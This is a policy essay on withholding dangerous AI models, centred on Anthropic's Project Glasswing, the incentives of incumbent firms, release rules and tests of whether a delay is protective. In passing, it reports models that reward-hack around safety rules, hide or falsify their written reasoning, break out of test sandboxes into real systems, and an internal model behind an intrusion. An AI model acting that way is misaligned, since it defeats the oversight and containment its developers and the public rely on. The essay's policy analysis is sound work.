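| An AI model that finds and exploits flaws | Yes, probably within a year | Yes, if they have people to write patches | For each flaw, but not for the model |

The security case for secrecy is weakest for GCHQ, because the knowledge mainly protected people, and strongest for the reactor work. Recombinant DNA doesn't fit the table because the danger was an accident rather than an attack, though Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the same questions apply if careless users take the place of attackers.

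### Where AI models differ

Models are easy to copy. In 1940, a country that knew graphite worked as a moderator still needed tonnes of very pure graphite and uranium to build a reactor, and then factories to turn the reactor's output into a bomb. Model weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can use it the same day. Models also make older publications more useful to attackers. The journals published the H5N1 papers for experts in virology, and a capable model could help people with less training follow them. That widens the Goldilocks zone for papers that can no longer be withheld.

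Substitutes also arrive much sooner now. IBM's method stayed out of the open literature for about 15 years, and Cocks's for more than three. Open-weight models now trail closed ones in hacking by months. The closest historical match is March 1939, when laboratories in Paris and New York, within weeks of each other, detected the neutrons released by fission. As Joliot pointed out, one laboratory's silence does little in such a race unless the other also stays silent. Two AI companies separately found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, which suggests that long delays have ended even in cryptography.

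**A company that holds a dual-use AI model often sells access to it.** The physicists of 1939 competed for credit and research money, and Szilard tried to reduce what they would lose by waiting. Journals would record the date of each withheld paper, and in 1940 he proposed a fund to compensate young physicists who held back their papers. A company may lose far more by waiting than any such fund could cover. Commey writes a private laboratory's payoff as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. If χ is 0.1, a release that earns $100 million and does $500 million of harm is still worth $50 million to the laboratory. Liability for damage would raise χ, but a promise to behave responsibly might not.

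A hosted model is easier to control than a published paper, because the company can cut off a customer. The 2011 advisory board wanted to give details only to scientists who needed them, but found nobody to run the system. Anthropic's planned access scheme for life-science researchers is such a system, although the company decides who qualifies rather than a public body.

### Comparisons that fail

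Software disclosure is a poor guide to releasing a whole model. A deadline of 30 or 90 days makes sense for a single flaw because a patch ends the danger from it, but no patch ends the danger from a model that can keep finding new flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected the comparison for a different reason. They expected AI to exploit people's habits more than their software, and a patch cannot fix a habit such as trusting a familiar voice. Their example was criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their argument about habits still holds for voice cloning, but it is weaker for models like Mythos Preview, which find software flaws that maintainers can fix.

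The atomic bomb is a bad comparison for hacking models, because early access gave nobody a defence against the bomb. It is a better comparison for models that could help design a virus, though a laboratory still has to make the virus, and governments can control the materials and equipment as well as the knowledge.

AI research is too large for the kind of pre-publication review used in cryptography. Wallerstein thought that scheme depended on having a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year and one agency able to judge them. AI research has many thousands of authors, and no agency could read everything they write. Reviewing only the few laboratories that train the largest models would come much closer to the conditions of 1982.

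Asilomar, which people often cite as a model for pausing AI, does not work as a guide to public releases, because the scientists there were trying to prevent their own accidents and everyone they needed was willing to cooperate. It is a better guide for the tests of 2026, in which models that were supposed to stay inside a simulation broke into real systems. Laboratories could match containment to a model's ability, as biologists matched it to the organism, and keep any model that can break into computers off the internet until someone has checked that the test environment is sealed.

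## How delay can entrench incumbents

A company that keeps a dangerous model from attackers also keeps it from competitors, and it gains from this even if its safety reasons are good. Commey lists what a provider protects by controlling access: subscription revenue, dependent customers, data about how they use the model, and control over the products that other firms build on it. The provider keeps these benefits whether or not the delay gives defenders useful time, so it may want to restrict a model for longer than is good for everyone else. Conversely, a company may release a model too early in order to undercut a rival's product, if the harm from misuse would fall on other people.

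### Four ways to gain while others wait

Firms that get a release, warning or patch early can secure and improve their products before their competitors do. When the Meltdown and Spectre embargo ended in January 2018, the largest cloud companies had already protected most of their machines, while the smaller host DigitalOcean was still working out what the flaws meant for its customers. A business choosing a cloud provider that week had good reason to pick one of the largest. The early warning also made those companies' customers safer, so the only way to remove the commercial advantage without losing some of that protection was to warn more of their competitors.

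The holder of an unreleased model can also keep using it while others cannot. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mathematicians elsewhere had only weaker models. This advantage matters more in AI research, because a laboratory that uses its best model to help build the next one pulls further ahead during the delay.

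The holder usually decides who counts as trustworthy, too. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes an example from the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic told users when a safeguard passed their request to a weaker model, but didn't tell those it suspected of distillation. AI researchers accused Anthropic of secretly hampering open models, and two days after the launch the company apologised and made the safeguard visible. Preventing distillation has a security rationale, since a distilled copy would probably lack the original's safeguards. But it also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

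Finally, a delay required by law costs small firms more than large ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that every new model must wait 60 days for a review. A start-up that spends $5 million a month and has nothing else to sell uses up $10 million of its investors' money during the wait. A large company keeps selling its older models, and the start-up can't yet win over that company's customers.

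Nobody has measured this effect for AI models, but there is evidence from medicine. The economist Ariel Stern found that American regulators took about seven months longer to approve the first high-risk medical device of a new kind than later ones, and that small firms were less likely to be the first to enter a new market. Approval was much faster where the regulator had published objective guidelines. This suggests that publishing the standard a model has to meet would be a simple way to speed up AI reviews.

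### Who was in Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing with eleven American partners. Seven were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud business. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike specialise in security. The only bank was JPMorganChase, and the only nonprofit was the Linux Foundation. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had invested in Anthropic or announced plans to. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access, but Anthropic did not name them in the announcement.

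In June, Anthropic acknowledged that the first group of defenders had not represented power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware well. According to Just Security, European allies were sidelined, and they asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, roughly quadrupling its size. The new group covered the five missing industries and included many vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as the enlarged Glasswing included.

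Anthropic did not have complete control over the list. Just Security reported in the spring that the US administration was resisting a plan to add 70 organisations. The company says it worked closely with the government before the June expansion, but neither has said whether officials kept anyone out.

The four mechanisms apply to Glasswing to different degrees:

- **Early recipients.** This one clearly applies. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco sell security products, and most of their competitors were not in the project. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Mythos Preview to the other participants through their cloud services, so they could earn money from the programme as well as protection.
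- **Use by the holder.** Mythos Preview is good at programming in general, but partners received it for defensive work. Anthropic's own staff could presumably use it for anything. The company did use it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which its own systems depend on. Everyone who installs the resulting patches benefits.
- **Choice of the trustworthy.** Anthropic chose the members. OpenAI took a dig at this when it announced its rival programme, saying that it avoids "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". But OpenAI also decides whose identity and purpose are good enough for its own programme.
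- **Delay by law.** No law required Glasswing. The alarm over Mythos did lead to the government's review of new models, so the project may have indirectly created a delay that others will have to bear.

### Three critics and their remedies

The Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, argued in June that gated releases and export controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and government agencies, and divert money and attention from fixing weak infrastructure. It noted that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's 2027 budget. It would prioritise resilience through faster patching, more resources for the people who do it, and tools that detect intruders by their behaviour even when the flaw they used is unknown. It also wants governments to support open models.

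Delay and resilience may compete for politicians' attention, but they don't compete for money, since Anthropic's decision to withhold a model took nothing from CISA's budget. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. A delay is useful largely because it gives people time to do the work the think tank recommends.

Bruce Schneier is concerned that one company decides which infrastructure gets defended first. In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us* (Schneier on Security), he argues that people who never had a say will bear the consequences of Anthropic's mistakes. He also thinks that 50 companies, however well chosen, lack the knowledge to protect specialised software such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. Mythos Preview is probably weaker on such code because its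 training data included less of it, but an attacker who knows the field could compensate for that weakness. Schneier proposes internationally coordinated audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but does not ask for a general release.

Later figures support Schneier's demand for fuller data. In April, Anthropic said that contractors agreed with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 findings. By late May, according to Anthropic, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62%. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but the April figure made the model's severity ratings look too reliable. The May update also reported that about 9% of the checked findings were false alarms, which answered one of Schneier's questions.

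Free Systems' *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?*, a newsletter article by an academic who helped design Meta's Oversight Board, is more hopeful about the project but warns that a badly designed version could become a cartel. Competitors would then have to ask for licences that Anthropic and other incumbents had reasons to withhold. The article proposes an independent body with its own board and funding that every leading laboratory would join. It lists four things that make self-regulation credible: independent expert assessment, consequences for staying out, broad membership, and an outside authority, such as a regulator or court, to back the body's judgements.

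The best precedent for an industry safety body for AI is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which every American nuclear utility joined after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The nuclear industry's safety record improved, but the industry also stagnated for decades. Free Systems argues that such a body for AI wouldn't need a new law, because the US Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that publicly adopt a code and then break it.

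The article also suggests that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to host any model without the body's certificate. That would give laboratories a strong reason to join, but a cartel would keep newcomers out the same way. All three companies are founding members of Glasswing and develop AI models themselves. Free Systems wants published tests and short deadlines for reviews, which would reduce the danger. A right of appeal to someone outside the industry would reduce it further.

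### The case for a short list

Anthropic has replied to complaints about the narrow membership by saying that fixing the partners' code reduces the risk for the many organisations that rely on it, and so for billions of people. This is a good argument for software that vendors update centrally. A school that uses Windows or an iPhone benefits from Microsoft's or Apple's early access without being a partner itself. Early access does much less for a hospital with an insulin pump whose manufacturer was not a partner, or with computers too old to receive patches.

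The company also argues that releasing such a model without strong safeguards would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. That is a strong reason not to have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic limited access to 50 organisations instead of 500. Giving access to vetted medical device makers would not have helped many criminals. But each extra member adds some risk of a leak, and Anthropic had few people to vet applicants.

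Even if both arguments are correct, the partners may have gained commercially. A delay can protect billions of people and also strengthen the companies that supply them. Policymakers should try to preserve that protection while reducing the advantage to those companies.

### Models that never leave the company

The hardest case is a model that its developer keeps for its own use. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to use future frontier models only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

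The employees had two main technical worries. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning.

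OpenAI responded that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had already delayed training a recent model to improve its security.

Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, and the July intrusion at Hugging Face illustrates it. Commey reports that OpenAI's investigation in August found IM1, a research model the company had never released, mainly responsible, so keeping the model internal did not protect Hugging Face.

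Whether a developer can justify using an unreleased model internally depends on which danger led it to withhold the model. If the danger is misuse by outsiders, the developer can reasonably use the model under tight security while improving the safeguards. If the danger is that nobody can control the model, its employees can't either, and the reason not to sell the model is also a reason not to connect it to the company's own systems. A developer that cites loss of control while using the model to write its next product is hard to believe.

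Keeping a model for internal use also produces the largest private gain. Glasswing gave at least some outside defenders the model, but when a model stays internal, nobody outside gets a head start, and the developer benefits every day with no reason to set an end date. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports a proposal to offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Patients and engineers could benefit without the developer handing over the model, but the developer would still choose which industries to help, and it might compete with some of them. A developer could show good faith by using such a model only for safety research, defence and published science until others can use it too.

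### What the rules require before a release

Few rules require a developer to wait, and as of early December 2026 none lets an outside auditor set the date.

| | Before releasing a model, the developer | Who outside can stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal framework | May give the government up to 30 days' access | Nobody, under the framework |
| White House accord | Has promised internal controls, an outside auditor and board oversight | Nobody |
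| California | Must publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Nobody |
| European Union | Must test the model, reduce serious risks and notify the Commission | The Commission, mainly once the model is on the market |
| United Kingdom | Has no specific duty; AISI tests models by agreement | Nobody |

The American framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the government finished the framework in August. The NSA runs classified tests of a model's abilities, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and selected "trusted partners" may also get early access. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release.

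A voluntary review shouldn't hurt small firms much, but the way the government designed this one could favour large ones. 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies* reports that major AI companies worked closely with the White House on the drafting and that the details would stay secret. A start-up that wasn't involved can't prepare for standards it hasn't seen. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asked the president to publish the framework. The clause on trusted partners also needs published criteria, or it could turn Glasswing's hand-picked list into government policy.

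The administration can stop a model by other means. The Commerce Department issued the June export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to TAG24's *Trump sets White House meeting with top AI execs*. It did so only after Anthropic had released the models.

Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that also checks them, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

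On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company picks its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord prescribes no common testing method. An auditor who finds that the controls don't work can tell the board committee. The committee could then hold the model back, but the reported terms don't require it to.

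The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, and notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing a threshold for training compute. Developers that signed the voluntary code of practice also send the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time of release, and generally have to use outside evaluators. The developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and to fine it for refusing.

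Models kept for internal use mostly fall outside these rules. The AI Act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. California requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state can't order them to stop that use.

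Some bills in Congress would go further. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a bill that would require federal approval for every advanced model and a federal charter for every company that builds one. The charter would be a serious obstacle for newcomers, but the bill has little chance of passing. On 1 October, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked another AI safety bill in the Senate.

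All these rules and proposals deal with developers that release too early. None gives an excluded hospital or software maintainer a way to argue that a developer is waiting too long or giving early access to too few users.

### Who should decide

ARI's *After Mythos* argues that the decision to release a dangerous model should not rest on the developer's judgement alone. It recommends independent oversight and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Airlines and the energy industry have long used safety cases, and AI developers can also write one to justify a delay. Commey suggests that a developer's release memo should name the groups a decision affects, estimate each group's chance of getting the capability elsewhere, and list the events that would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign open-weight model.

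Somebody independent has to read it, and the obvious candidates all have a stake. The developer earns money from scarcity, and an industry body might protect its members. A government can weigh the public interest, but the NSA, which runs the American tests, also collects software flaws for spying. The Stimson Center adds that the review followed a public dispute between the administration and Anthropic over military use of Claude, so people have reason to worry that officials could use model reviews and export controls to punish a company.

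A workable compromise might be to let the developer, which knows the model best, withhold it for a short fixed period, then require the agreement of a panel without commercial or intelligence interests for any further delay. The panel could also hear appeals from defenders whom the developer had turned away. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for work like Glasswing's. By October it had instead moved Glasswing's members into the Cyber Verification Program, which it runs itself.

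### Six tests of a protective delay

Outsiders can rarely see a holder's motives, but they can check what it does. Six tests help to separate a delay that protects people from one that mainly serves the holder:

1. **A stated end condition.** The holder says what will end the delay, in terms that outsiders can check.
2. **Open criteria for access.** An organisation can find out what it must do to qualify and why the holder rejected it.
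3. **Widening access.** The group with early access grows, especially to defenders who can't buy protection elsewhere.
4. **Measured protection.** The holder reports patches written and installed as well as flaws found.
5. **A decider without a commercial stake.** Someone who doesn't profit from the delay can shorten it.
6. **Costs borne by the holder.** The holder gives up revenue or pays for the defensive work.

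A holder can fail some of these tests for good reasons. For instance, Anthropic could not have set up an independent panel in the first week of April. But a holder that still fails most of them after six months has probably stopped trying to meet them.

### Glasswing and the Meltdown embargo on the tests

| Test | Project Glasswing | Meltdown and Spectre embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Stated end condition | Partly | Yes |
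| Open criteria for access | Partly, and better since October | No |
| Widening access | Yes | Hardly |
| Measured protection | Partly | Partly |
| Decider without a stake | No | No |
| Costs borne by the holder | Partly | Mostly not |

The chip embargo was set to end on 9 January 2018, although a leak ended it six days early. The end of Glasswing depended only on Anthropic's judgement of its own safeguards. However, Anthropic released a safeguarded model after 63 days and published a progress report well within the 90 days it had promised.

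Intel and the other companies in the embargo published no criteria for whom to tell, and the developers of smaller operating systems heard late or not at all. Anthropic at first described its criteria for access only loosely, as building or maintaining critical software. It widened access in June, and in August its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a larger Cyber Verification Program. In October Anthropic split the program into three tiers. Any security team can apply for them, but Anthropic still decides every application.

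The embargo protected the large cloud companies' customers, but the evidence for that comes from the companies themselves, and other providers had barely begun to protect theirs. Glasswing's partners have not published how many of their flaws they fixed. The open-source figures are better documented but worse, with about one report in eight patched by November.

Neither delay passes the test of who decides. The chipmakers, which stood to lose sales from bad news, decided largely for themselves whom to tell. Project Zero's deadline limited their freedom, but Project Zero belongs to Google, whose cloud business was among those told early. In Glasswing, the company that built the model chose who could use it, with some pressure from the US government.

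Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for two months. It also offered up to $100 million in credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. But credits cost the company less than their face value, and the alarm about the model was good publicity. Participants who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

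Intel sold flawed chips throughout the seven months of the embargo and launched a new generation of desktop processors in October 2017. In November its chief executive sold as many of his shares as the company's rules allowed. Intel said the sale had nothing to do with the flaws. The company later paid for fixes and faced dozens of lawsuits, but customers bore much of the burden. The fixes slowed some of their computers, and many customers had bought the chips without knowing about the flaws. The embargo could have protected people just as well if Intel had promised a refund to everyone who bought an affected processor after 1 June.
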